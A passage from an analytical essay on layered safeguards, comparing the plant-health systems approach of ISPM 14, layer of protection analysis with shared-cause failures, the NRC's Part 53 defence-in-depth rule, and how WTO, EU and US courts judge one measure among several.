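Officials do a similar sum when they decide whether to admit fruit that may carry insects. The international standard is *The use of integrated measures in a systems approach* (IPPC 2017), which the International Plant Protection Convention, the treaty body for plant health, adopted in 2002 as ISPM 14. A *systems approach* combines several measures to reach the level of protection the importing country requires. A grower might trap insects in the orchard, pick the fruit before it is ripe and chill it on the ship.

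Under ISPM 14, one reason to use a systems approach is that the individual measures are "not adequate" to meet the importing country's requirements. Other reasons are that a single strong measure is unavailable, harms the fruit or costs too much. Every required measure must still be clearly defined, effective, mandatory and open to monitoring by the national plant-health authority. The importing country decides whether the combination is adequate.

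The standard also requires at least two measures to be independent of each other, and it explains independence with arithmetic. Suppose an inspection of a shipment and a restriction on where the fruit may go each have a 0.05 chance of failing. If the pest gets through only when both fail, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

By contrast, a glasshouse might rely on double doors and screens over its openings, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. An insect needs only one gap, so the glasshouse fails if either does. The chance of this is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, subtracting 0.01 so that cases where both fail aren't counted twice. ISPM 14 calls the doors and screens "dependent" measures, and together they form one independent measure.

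These definitions concern whether one measure backs up another, not whether both can fail for the same reason. The doors and screens are dependent because each is useless without the other, yet the sum of 0.19 assumes that they fail for unrelated reasons. The inspection and the movement restriction do back each other up, but multiplying their chances of failure also assumes that no single cause defeats both. If a dishonest exporter swaps the labels on the crates, inspectors may examine the wrong fruit and the infested crates may go to the region where the pest would thrive. The chance of both measures failing could then be as high as 0.05, twenty times the figure in the standard.

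The difficulty has bothered specialists too. Van Klinken (2025), in *Risk science to support systems approaches*, told the convention's governing commission that he found its definition of independence "very challenging to interpret and apply". Van Klinken, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed a simpler test. He and his colleagues had reviewed 1,800 plant-health measures and found that each reduced risk in one of four ways:

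- keeping pests away from the crop while it is vulnerable
- making the crop less vulnerable
- reducing the number of infested items
- making it harder for the pest to enter and establish itself in the importing country

On his test, two measures are independent if they work in different ways from this list.

He illustrated it with a hypothetical fruit grown in glasshouses. He dropped four of eight possible measures because they had little effect, including the glasshouse itself, which was only partly secure. The remaining four were trapping with follow-up action, a ban on fruit with surface damage, shipping the fruit while immature, and cold storage. His group's software estimated that the ban on surface damage would almost halve the risk of infestation and that each of the others would also reduce it substantially, so each measure passed the contribution test. But the shipment reached the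 required level of protection only with all four, so none passed the standalone sufficiency test.

Van Klinken's test is easier to apply than the one in ISPM 14, but it doesn't address shared causes of failure. Excluding damaged fruit and chilling the shipment are independent by his definition because they reduce risk in different ways. That difference makes a shared failure less likely, but one careless packing company could still neglect both.

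In his example, growers already shipped the fruit immature because it kept longer, so he saw no need to make that compulsory. If the importing country also trusted the industry to exclude damaged fruit and keep the shipment cold, it could make trapping the only compulsory measure. The risk would be the same, but the arrangement would no longer qualify as a systems approach, because only one of the four measures would be legally required and the industry would be free to stop the other three.

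### Layers of protection at a chemical plant

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries use a more formal method called *layer of protection analysis*. The analyst starts with one initiating event and one unwanted consequence. For example, the device that controls the level in a solvent tank might fail, and the tank might overflow into a river. The analyst then lists the safeguards between the event and the consequence and decides which to count.

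A safeguard counts as an *independent protection layer* only if it can prevent the consequence by itself when it works as designed. It must also not depend on the initiating event or on any other layer in the calculation, so an alarm gets no credit if it relies on the level sensor whose failure started the event. People at the plant must be able to confirm, through tests and records, that the layer works as often as the analyst assumes. Companies normally expect a layer to fail no more than one time in ten.

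The rest is multiplication. Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when the event happens. If *F* is the frequency of the initiating event and *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the probabilities for three layers, the frequency of the consequence is:

*F* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃

At the solvent tank, the level control might fail once a year. A separate high-level alarm tells an operator to close the inlet, an automatic valve closes it if the level keeps rising, and a wall around the tank holds whatever spills. If each of these three safeguards fails one time in ten, solvent reaches the river 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or about once in 1,000 years.

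The criteria contain a weak standalone test. Each layer must be *capable* of stopping the accident on its own, but it does not have to be *reliable* enough to meet the target on its own. The wall around the tank has to hold the whole spill, though it may fail one time in ten because someone left its drain open. Water treatment is different, because every stage lets some oocysts through even when it is working properly. A 0.5-log settling basin would not qualify as a protection layer, yet it receives credit at a waterworks. So regulators who say that a safeguard must "work on its own" may mean that it must be capable alone or that it must be reliable enough alone, and the second is much harder to achieve.

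Now suppose that one maintenance company looks after the alarm, the valve and the wall. Its mistakes sometimes disable all three at the same time. Assume that a tenth of each layer's failures are of this shared kind. Each layer still fails one time in ten overall, but that 0.1 now consists of 0.01 from the shared cause and 0.09 from causes of its own. The chance that all three fail is about:

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.011

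Solvent now reaches the river about once in 93 years instead of once in 1,000. Inspecting the alarm, the valve and the wall one by one would not reveal the change, because each works as well as before. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Reliability engineers call this way of splitting failures the *beta-factor model*, where beta is the fraction of failures that share a cause.

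The arithmetic also shows how much each layer would have to improve under different assumptions. The table gives the number of spills into the river each year, assuming one initiating event a year.

| Layers | No shared failures | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| Four, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
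| Three, each failing 1 time in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

In a plant with three poorly separated layers, adding a fourth that the same company maintains barely helps, because the shared cause would disable it too. A fourth layer that had nothing in common with the others would cut the figure from about 0.011 to 0.0011.

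The last row corresponds to standalone sufficiency. If the target is 0.001 spills a year, a layer that has to meet it on its own can fail only once in 1,000 demands, which is a hundred times better than the layers in the original example. The plant then meets its target no matter how many causes the layers share, because all three cannot fail together more often than any one of them fails. Under the other rows, the plant's owner has to know something about what fraction of failures is shared. For example, layers that fail one time in 100 almost exactly meet the target if a tenth of their failures are shared, but miss it by a factor of ten if all of them are.

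The shared fraction is hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a layer fails no more than one time in ten takes about 30 successful tests in a row, and showing that it fails no more than one time in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Both are feasible for a valve that engineers can test every day, but testing layers separately doesn't show how often they fail at once. Engineers would have to test the layers together or wait for real accidents, and at one initiating event a year the wait would be very long. Analysts usually estimate the shared fraction from experience with similar equipment and judgment about what the layers have in common. This is better than assuming the fraction is zero, but it can miss a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

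### Part 53 and the single very strong safeguard

A regulator who can't measure the shared fraction can insist on more than one safeguard whatever the calculations show. The NRC did this in Part 53, its licensing rule for advanced reactors. The rule is a voluntary alternative to the older licensing routes (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026) and took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

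The rule's ban on sole reliance is the last paragraph of section 53.250, *Defense in depth* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026). The two paragraphs before it give its purpose. A plant must have "appropriate" defence in depth to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis, including gaps in knowledge and modelling, and doubts about how well barriers will hold back radioactive material and how reliable equipment, staff and management programmes will be.

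A very strong safeguard might still need a second one, because the estimate of its strength could be wrong. Suppose an applicant calculates that a safety feature will fail once in a million demands, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation rests on a mistake and the feature actually fails one time in ten. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the applicant's figure. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate further would not help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible mistake. A mediocre second safeguard that fails one time in ten would reduce the risk tenfold, provided the same mistake did not affect it.

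That proviso is important, but Part 53 deals with it only in general terms. The Code of Federal Regulations defines defence in depth for these reactors as "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense", but does not say how independent the layers must be or how much the weaker one must do. An applicant could pair an excellent safeguard with a feeble one and argue that it no longer relied exclusively on the first. The NRC would have to answer that the pairing was not "appropriate", which is much the same kind of judgment it had to make under Part 63.

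In March 2026 the NRC (2026) published its replies to 915 comments on the proposed rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the NRC to delete section 53.250. It said that the older rules achieved defence in depth as a philosophy without such a requirement, and that the new text prescribed features instead of outcomes. If the section stayed, the institute suggested saying that defence in depth "may include increased safety margin and redundant layers of protection". Under that wording, an applicant could perhaps have satisfied the section by making one safeguard stronger.

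The NRC refused. It said the older rules do not need a separate section on defence in depth because their detailed technical requirements, written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, already impose layers. Part 53 lets applicants choose how to meet broad safety criteria, so without an explicit requirement, an applicant could propose measures that only prevent accidents and do nothing to limit their consequences, or the reverse. This is a good answer to the institute's comparison with the older rules, because a regulator that stops listing the required barriers has more need of a general rule requiring barriers.

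Two other commenters made a better argument. They accepted the requirement to compensate for uncertainty, but objected that the ban on sole reliance would apply even when an applicant had given reasonable assurance that it had dealt with the uncertainty. Taken literally, this is correct, because the ban only makes a difference when someone believes a single safeguard is enough. The NRC replied that international standards and its own earlier work contain a similar concept, and that critics who cited the older framework had overlooked how much it prescribed. That explains where the ban came from but does not really answer the objection. A stronger reply would have been that an applicant can only deal with the uncertainties it has recognised, and a second safeguard also offers some protection against those it has missed.

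The NRC did make one change. It had proposed that the safety analysis may not "rely upon" a single feature, and in the final text it changed this to "exclusively rely upon". The NRC described this as bringing the text into line with its original explanation, but the added word settles an ambiguity in the no-sole-reliance rule in favor of the weaker reading. The other safeguards must contribute something, but they need not be sufficient if the strongest one fails. The older rules contain a *single-failure criterion*, which requires a safety system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. The NRC explained that a design under Part 53 does not have to accommodate single failures in that sense.

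Another commenter asked the NRC to extend the ban to design-basis accidents. The NRC declined because Part 53 uses those accidents mainly to decide which equipment counts as safety-related and how well it must perform. Part 53 controls overall risk through analysis of the other accidents as well, including very unlikely ones.

The same commenter was worried about *inherent characteristics*, such as a fuel whose physics slows the nuclear reaction as it heats up. The commenter wanted designers to rely on such a property as the sole means of protection only if tests showed it to be at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC agreed with that limit. It also said that the ban's wording does not stop applicants from counting inherent characteristics, and that they must support each one with analysis, tests or operating experience. It didn't say clearly whether a design could rely on one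 well-tested property alone. For some advanced reactors, the ban may matter most in that case.

### Structuralists and rationalists

The dispute over section 53.250 repeats one from the 1990s, when the NRC began to make more use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, the systematic calculation of how often each kind of accident will occur. In May 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, complained to the agency's chairman in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". The committee said these appeals had delayed sensible changes to the rules, including those on steam-generator leaks and digital control systems. It attached a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers that described two schools of thought.

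*Structuralists* say defence in depth lies in the structure of the regulations and of the plants that comply with them. They derive the requirements by repeatedly asking what happens if a barrier fails. They also insist on a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them quickly and limiting their effects, so a reactor must have a containment building and an emergency plan however unlikely it is to need them.

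*Rationalists* start with numerical limits, for example on how often the reactor core may suffer damage. They calculate whether the plant meets the limits, then examine the uncertainties in the calculation and add safeguards to compensate for them. They use these added safeguards, their defence in depth, to support the risk calculation, whereas structuralists use the calculation to measure how well a plant has achieved defence in depth.

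The two schools agree about most plants most of the time, but they disagree about containment. A structuralist would require it however low the calculated chance of core damage, but the committee noted that a rationalist might conceivably accept a reactor without it if that chance were low enough.

In 1999, Sorensen and colleagues credited the structuralist approach with serving the industry well on safety, but they thought it had sometimes imposed too heavy a burden and had missed some important accidents because nobody had looked at the reactor as one system. Their example was a loss of coolant through a connected low-pressure system, which probabilistic risk assessment uncovered. In such an accident the coolant can escape outside the containment building, so one break both drains the reactor and bypasses the barrier meant to limit the damage. A list of barriers, each with its own requirement,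 would not show that one pipe can defeat two of them.

The risk calculations also had gaps. According to the committee, analysts estimated the frequency of fires that could damage the cables of several redundant systems at one location. They took the general rate of fires from experience and multiplied it by subjective guesses about what share of fires would be large enough and what share would start in the critical place. The calculations left out the effects of smoke. For both problems the committee favoured prescriptive rules, such as strict controls and regular inspections where the cables run close together, and barriers against smoke.

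For risks that analysts can calculate, the committee proposed limiting the uncertainty as well as the risk itself. In its example, core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment fails in half of those accidents. Earlier studies had found that this performance was generally good enough to meet the NRC's goal for the risk of prompt death. If the uncertainty in the risk estimate exceeded an agreed value, the designer would have to strengthen the containment or reduce the estimated risk until the uncertainty became acceptable. This would settle how much defence in depth is enough, a question both schools had left open. But somebody would still have to choose the agreed value and allow for whatever the analysts had left out, and the committee admitted that this would take considerable judgment.

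Sorensen and colleagues considered two options for the NRC. It could adopt the rationalist view throughout, or it could keep the structuralist view for the main lines of defence and use the rationalist view for the details beneath them. They called the second option a pragmatic approach. However, they had little doubt that the first would "ultimately provide the strongest theoretical foundation", and they expected the NRC to move towards it once risk models could cover most of the important phenomena.

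Twenty-seven years later, Part 53 looks more like the combination, with a rationalist requirement to compensate for uncertainty and a structuralist ban on sole reliance. The Nuclear Energy Institute and the two commenters who wanted to remove the ban were in effect asking the NRC to complete the move that Sorensen and colleagues predicted.

The NRC was probably right to keep the ban, even though risk models have improved a great deal and are the best tool for finding shared failures that somebody has thought to look for. But a model multiplies the failure probabilities of two safeguards unless the analyst specifies a connection between them. An overlooked connection makes the system look safer and does not show up as uncertainty, so the rationalist sees nothing to compensate for.

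The ban is still a crude remedy. A plant with two cooling systems complies even if the cables for both run through one room, where a single fire could disable both systems. Separating the cables requires a specific rule or an analyst who considers fire.

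## How trade and European courts judge one measure among several

Judges often have to decide whether one measure among several is "necessary", but they seldom have failure rates they can multiply together, as engineers can for layers of protection. Trade treaties and EU law let a government restrict imports or foreign businesses to protect health or prevent crime, provided the restriction is necessary. A company or country challenging one of the measures can argue that it would not solve the problem by itself, or that nobody can tell whether it made any difference because the government took so many other measures at the same time.

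The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the EU's Court of Justice both ask whether a necessary measure contributes to its aim, and neither requires it to be sufficient on its own. Contribution is a much easier standard to meet than sufficiency, but it can be very hard to prove when several measures start at about the same time.

### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

At the WTO, a panel decided each dispute first and the Appellate Body heard appeals. The leading decision on this problem is the Appellate Body's *Brazil* (2007), which trade lawyers call *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*. A retreaded tyre is a used tyre with a new tread. It wears out sooner than a new tyre, and international standards let manufacturers retread a passenger-car tyre only once, so an imported retreaded car tyre cannot be retreaded again. Discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue and yellow fever breed,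 and they give off toxic smoke when they burn.

The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, challenged Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres. Brazil did not deny that the ban broke the general rule against import bans. It relied on Article XX(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Because Brazil was claiming an exception, it had to show that the ban was necessary.

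The ban was one of several measures. Brazil also banned imports of used tyres, so that its own retreaders would have to use tyres from Brazilian roads. Manufacturers and importers of new tyres had to collect and dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. Domestic retreaders were exempt from that duty if they processed tyres used in Brazil.

The Europeans said the panel should have calculated how much Brazil's ban on imported retreads reduced the number of waste tyres. The panel reasoned instead that drivers who could not buy a foreign retread would buy either a new tyre, which lasts longer, or a Brazilian retread, which reuses a tyre already in the country. It checked that Brazil had the factories to retread tyres and that at least some Brazilian tyres were fit for retreading. The WTO Appellate Body accepted this reasoning, though it said that estimates would have been very useful.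 It explained that some health and environmental problems may need a comprehensive policy of many interacting measures, and that the contribution of one measure may be difficult to isolate in the short term. A government may therefore show a measure's contribution through projections, or through hypotheses that it has tested against evidence.

Brazil had also argued that even a marginal gain would make the ban necessary, because Brazil aimed to reduce the risk as far as possible. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that an import ban restricts trade as much as any measure can, so it must be apt to make a *material* contribution, not a marginal or insignificant one. It held that Brazil's ban met this test as a key element of the wider strategy.

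A simplified example shows why a court has to consider the two import bans together. Suppose Brazilian drivers buy ten million retreads a year and foreign casings (the bodies of used tyres) are always cheaper. If Brazil bans only finished retreads, its firms will import ten million casings and retread them. If it bans only casings, drivers will buy ten million foreign retreads. Either way, ten million foreign tyres end up as waste in Brazil, whereas the two bans together keep them all out.

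So each ban achieves nothing alone but keeps out ten million tyres when the other is in place. A court that applied standalone sufficiency would strike down both, even though they work together. The contribution test avoids this because it measures each safeguard's effect given the others. However, it attributes all ten million tyres to each ban, so the contributions add up to twenty million, twice the actual number.

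The Europeans proposed that, instead of banning imports of retreaded tyres, Brazil should better enforce its ban on used tyres and its collection scheme. The Appellate Body replied that these measures complemented the import ban and could not substitute for it, and that replacing one element of the policy with another would weaken the policy by reducing the synergies between them. This is right about the measures themselves but less convincing about better enforcement, which Brazil by definition did not already have. If a government could always answer that a proposed improvement belonged to its existing policy, it would never have to consider whether carrying out one measure properly would make another unnecessary.

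Brazil still lost because Article XX forbids a government to apply even a necessary measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries. Brazil admitted certain retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against it in a case that Uruguay brought. Brazilian courts had also issued injunctions that let local firms import used casings. The panel found fault only with the casing imports, since they came in large numbers and the Mercosur tyres did not. The WTO Appellate Body held that the discrimination should be judged by the reason for it. Obeying a tribunal or a court has nothing to do with reducing waste tyres, and both exceptions worked against that aim, the Mercosur one "to however small a degree".

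The two halves of the ruling are in some tension. The Appellate Body assumed that the ban on used tyres kept foreign casings out when it found that the ban on retreaded tyres contributed, but it accepted that casings were coming in when it considered discrimination. The retread ban must therefore have contributed less in practice than on paper, and the Appellate Body never said whether that smaller contribution would still have been material. It did observe that the panel could have judged the ban and the Mercosur exemption together, as a partial ban. An inspector or court that applies the contribution test must also choose whether to assume that the other safeguards work as written, because a safeguard may look useful only on that assumption.

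### Plain packaging and larger warnings

The effect of a single measure was harder to isolate in the WTO dispute over Australia's tobacco packaging. A 2011 law required tobacco companies to sell their products in packs of a standard shape, colour and finish, with the brand name in a standard typeface. Related laws required graphic health warnings over 75% of the front of a cigarette pack and 90% of the back, according to the McCabe Centre, an Australian institute that works on law and cancer. The Australian Government's *Tobacco Plain Packaging PIR* (2016), a review of the policy after it took effect, explains that the plain packs and the larger warnings both became compulsory on 1 December 2012 and were meant to work together. The government was also raising tobacco taxes.

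Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO about Australia's plain packaging of tobacco. Ukraine later withdrew (Mitchell and Samlidis, *The Implications of the WTO Tobacco Plain Packaging Disputes for Public Health*, 2021), and a panel rejected the other four complaints in 2018. Cuba and Indonesia accepted the result, according to the Australian law blog IPwars (*Tobacco Plain Packaging Laws Upheld by WTO Appellate Body*, 2020), but Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed. They lost again in the Appellate Body's *Australia* (2020).

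The complainants relied mainly on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, under which a product rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Unlike in Brazil's case, the burden of proof was on the complainants, who had to show that Australia's plain packaging was not necessary.

The complaining countries mainly argued that plain packaging did nothing at all. They said the figures collected since 2012 showed no resulting fall in smoking, and the Dominican Republic argued that evidence of what had happened was worth far more than predictions. As a fallback, they said that even if plain packaging did help, other measures could help as much while restricting trade less.

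The panel found that smoking fell faster between December 2012 and September 2015 than before. The steeper fall alone did not show which policy caused it, so both sides submitted econometric models that tried to hold other influences constant. Taxes rise on known dates and by known amounts, which lets an economist estimate how much of the fall they explain and attribute some of the rest to packaging. Tasneem Chipty, an economist whose reports Australia submitted, estimated that the packaging changes had lowered the smoking rate by about 0.55 percentage points.

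That estimate covers plain packs and larger warnings together, as does the panel's own finding of a statistically significant effect on smoking and cigarette sales. The statistics could partly separate the effect of packaging from that of tax, but they couldn't isolate the effect of plain packs because every pack in the country also got larger warnings at the same time, leaving no group of smokers who had seen only one change.

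The panel relied on research on unbranded packs done before Australia's law took effect. That research examined the three ways Australia expected the law to work: making tobacco less appealing, making the health warnings more effective, and stopping packs from misleading people about the danger. It did not measure how many people stopped smoking. The panel considered evidence about the appeal of packs relevant only so far as it helped to predict smoking, but it thought it reasonable to expect that less appealing products would affect what consumers did.

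The panel concluded that plain packaging, "in combination with" Australia's other tobacco controls, was capable of reducing smoking and had done so. Honduras objected that this was a finding about the whole policy, not the measure it had challenged. The objection has some force because a useless measure could also be part of a successful combination. But the panel had said that, even within a wider policy, it still had to identify what plain packaging itself contributed. One of the three ways plain packaging was meant to work was by making the warnings on packs more effective, which it cannot do if there are no warnings. Testing it without the other safeguards would therefore have removed part of its intended effect.

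The WTO Appellate Body found that the panel erred twice, by criticising models for *non-stationarity* and *multicollinearity* without giving the parties a proper chance to respond. Non-stationarity means that a series drifts over time, so two unrelated trends can seem connected. Multicollinearity means that several possible causes, such as regulatory measures, move so closely together that a model cannot tell their effects apart. The Appellate Body held that the panel's errors did not affect its conclusion about the smoking rate.

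The other, more serious error was that the panel had preferred Australia's model of cigarette consumption without addressing the Dominican Republic's criticisms of it. The Appellate Body set aside the finding based on that preference, that econometric evidence suggested plain packaging had helped to reduce cigarette sales.

The Appellate Body nevertheless upheld the panel's overall conclusion. A panel's error leads to reversal only if the conclusion lacks a sufficient basis once the error is removed. The panel had relied on five strands of evidence from the period since 2012, which were the appeal of the products, the trend in the smoking rate, models of the smoking rate, the trend in consumption, and models of consumption. The complainants had successfully challenged only the consumption models. The panel had also given more weight to the earlier research than to the later figures, because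 the later figures covered at most three years and the effects were hard to isolate. The Appellate Body thought the panel was entitled to do so.

This result was reasonable because the complainants had to prove that plain packaging had no effect. The evidence on the size of its effect was much weaker. The panel had called the contribution "meaningful", but the Appellate Body said that this word mattered only for the comparison with other measures, and that any contribution was enough to defeat the complainants' main argument.

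As alternatives to plain packaging, the complainants proposed a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, higher taxes, better public campaigns, and advance official approval of each pack design. The panel found that neither any one of these nor all four together would achieve as much while restricting trade less. The complainants had a difficult task because the panel had found that plain packaging restricted trade only by reducing smoking and therefore imports. Any alternative that reduced smoking equally would presumably reduce imports equally.

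### Sixteen requirements for New Zealand's apples

In *Australia – Apples* (2010), Australia wanted the Appellate Body to judge its import requirements as a set, not one by one. It had agreed to admit apples from New Zealand, which it had kept out since the 1920s for fear of fire blight, a bacterial disease, but it attached a long list of requirements. For fire blight, New Zealand had to have orchards inspected for symptoms, suspend for the rest of the season any block of trees that showed them, and have the fruit disinfected at the packing house. Other requirements covered a fungal disease and an insect, the apple leafcurling midge.

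New Zealand challenged Australia's requirements both individually and as a whole under the WTO agreement on plant and animal health, which requires measures to rest on scientific evidence. Australia argued that the individual requirements did not all count as measures in their own right. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the sixteen requirements still in dispute were plant-health measures both individually and as a whole.

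Reviewing each requirement separately did not mean that each had to keep the disease out alone. One of the sixteen requirements was that New Zealand have an orchard inspection method developed and approved, which does not by itself stop bacteria. If each requirement had needed to be sufficient alone, hardly any could have survived, and the *systems approach* of ISPM 14, which combines measures that are inadequate individually, would have been unlawful. The Appellate Body confirmed that Australia's analysis of the risks from fire blight and the midge lacked adequate scientific support. That flaw in the reasoning behind the requirements would have remained even if any one of them had been strong enough to work alone.

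New Zealand's proposed replacement did have to be close to sufficient on its own. New Zealand said that Australia could drop its fire-blight requirements and require only that apples be mature and free of symptoms. The panel agreed that this would be enough, but the Appellate Body reversed it because the panel had not properly established that the alternative would meet Australia's chosen level of protection. With the other fire-blight requirements gone, the alternative would have had to provide that protection alone. A defender of a layered regime can therefore accept that each measure need only contribute, and still demand that anyone who wants to replace them all with one measure show that it is sufficient.

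### One restriction at a time in the EU

EU law gives businesses a right to sell goods and services across borders. A government that restricts this right must justify the restriction under the proportionality test. In *Placanica* (2007), the Court of Justice told national judges to apply this test separately to each restriction in a law.

Italian prosecutors had charged Massimiliano Placanica and two other men who ran betting outlets for a British bookmaker, Stanley International Betting, without the permissions Italian law required. Italy limited the number of betting licences, barred companies listed on the stock market from bidding for them, required a separate police authorisation and punished offenders under the criminal law. It said these rules reduced gambling and kept criminals out of the business. The Court did not accept the first aim, because Italy had been expanding its betting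 market to raise revenue, but it accepted the second.

The Court then reached a different result on each restriction:

- It left the Italian courts to decide whether limiting the number of licences "genuinely contributes" to preventing crime.
- It held that barring listed companies altogether went too far, since Italy could check their representatives and main shareholders instead.
- It approved of police checks on operators and premises, which it said contributed to keeping them out of crime.
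- It held that Italy could not punish people for lacking permissions that it had unlawfully prevented them from obtaining.

Because the Court examined each restriction separately, the useful police checks could not save the ban on listed companies, and the unlawful ban did not invalidate the checks. For each restriction, the Court asked only whether it helped keep crime out of betting and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. It did not ask whether police checks could keep crime out without licences or penalties.

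The Scotch Whisky case shows how courts still consider other measures when judging one. In 2012 the Scottish Parliament passed a law allowing ministers to set a minimum price for alcohol, and ministers proposed 50 pence per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). The Scotch Whisky Association, a trade body for distillers, said that a minimum price restricted imports because foreign producers with low costs could no longer compete on price. In its 2015 judgment, the Court of Justice noted that the minimum price was one of forty measures in Scotland's alcohol strategy. It accepted that the price was an appropriate way to reduce drinking, particularly of the cheap alcohol that the heaviest drinkers tend to buy.

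The association argued that the measure was unnecessary because Scotland could achieve its aims with higher taxes on alcohol, which would leave low-cost producers free to undercut their rivals. The Court of Justice told the Scottish courts to examine whether tax could protect health as effectively. A government had to produce evidence, but it did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work equally well.

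In 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld Scotland's minimum pricing law for alcohol. It found that a tax would not work as well, because Scotland mainly wanted to reduce the harm that cheap, strong alcohol does to heavy drinkers in poor communities, and a tax large enough to do that would also raise prices for many moderate drinkers. The judges accepted that the policy was an experiment, and the law would lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament renewed it.

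The courts' treatment of alcohol tax is a better model than the Appellate Body's treatment of enforcement in the tyres case. The UK already taxed alcohol, so a higher tax was a stronger version of an existing measure, much as better enforcement would have been in Brazil. The Court of Justice asked whether strengthening the old measure would make the new one unnecessary, rather than dismissing the higher tax as a complement, and the Supreme Court answered with reasons specific to alcohol. A government can still win on this approach, but not just by pointing out that the two measures belong to one strategy.

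### How small a contribution is too small

The rulings set no common minimum.

| Rule | Contribution required | Who has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|
| Article XX(b), in the tyres case | Material, at least for an import ban | The government defending the measure |
| Technical Barriers to Trade, in the packaging case | More than none, with no fixed threshold | The country attacking the measure |
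| EU free movement, in *Placanica*, and Scotch Whisky | Genuine, as part of a consistent policy | The government defending the measure |

Under Article XX(b), how much a measure must contribute to its aim depends on how much it restricts trade. The WTO Appellate Body weighs the contribution, the restriction and the importance of the aim together, so a labelling rule could presumably survive with a smaller effect than a total ban would need. This is sensible, because a fixed minimum would treat a ban and a label alike and would threaten policies made up of many small steps. If each of forty measures cut a harm by 1%, a court applying a fixed minimum might call each one insignificant, although together they would cut the harm by about a third.

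None of the courts has said clearly what a measure's contribution should be compared with, and for backup safeguards the choice changes the result. Suppose a hazard would cause 100 accidents, a first safeguard prevents 99 of them, and a second stops 99% of whatever gets past the first. The second prevents 0.99 accidents, which is about 1% of the original harm but 99% of the residual risk. Residual risk is the better comparison for a regime of defence in depth, where a backup is meant to deal with what the first safeguard misses. Brazil's goal of reducing risk "to the maximum extent possible" suggests the same comparison, but the Appellate Body did not accept that this goal could make a measure necessary if its contribution was marginal. It may have been thinking only of import bans.

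A contribution can also be too small to detect. Suppose 17% of adults smoke and a measure lowers the rate by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to interview about 88,000 people before the measure and 88,000 after it. To detect a drop of a tenth of a point, they would need about 2.2 million each time. These figures assume that nothing else changed between the surveys, but in a layered regime something nearly always does.

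A party that has to prove or disprove an effect of that size will usually fail. The complainants in the packaging case would have struggled to show that plain packs had no effect, even if that were true. If Australia had needed to prove that plain packs alone made a material contribution, the national figures could not have helped it, and it would have had to rely on the earlier research.

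## How American courts and agencies treat partial measures

In American courts, how much a measure must accomplish depends on the standard of review, which depends on what the measure restricts and what Congress requires the agency to show. No single test, such as proportionality, applies to every measure. An ordinary safety rule is allowed to address only a small part of a problem. Some statutes also require the agency to justify the cost of each provision, and a government that restricts speech must usually produce evidence that the restriction helps.

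### One step at a time

In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. The Court said that a reform "may take one step at a time". Courts apply this principle to economic laws under *rational-basis review*, the most lenient standard, and uphold a law if a legislator could reasonably have thought it would help.

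In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to agencies. The EPA had refused a petition from environmental groups to limit greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. When Massachusetts and others sued, the EPA argued that they had no right to sue, because limits on American cars would make little difference while emissions from China and India kept rising. The Court answered that agencies, like legislatures, do not generally solve massive problems "in one fell swoop". American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and cutting those emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did.

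In this passage, the Supreme Court was explaining why a plaintiff has *standing*, the right to bring a case, to seek a partial remedy, but lawyers often cite it to defend rules that go only part of the way. The EPA had also said that even if it had the power to regulate cars, using it then would be an "inefficient, piecemeal approach" to climate change. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted those words in his dissent and thought the EPA was entitled to wait. The majority disagreed because Congress had told the EPA to regulate car emissions that, in the agency's judgment, "cause, or contribute to" dangerous air pollution. The EPA could decline only by finding that the gases did not contribute, or by explaining, with reasons drawn from the statute, why it could not decide.

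An agency may sometimes have to adopt a partial measure. Congress applied its contribution test to the source of the harm, not to the safeguard. A regulator who must act on every contributing source will inevitably issue rules that leave most of the harm untouched.

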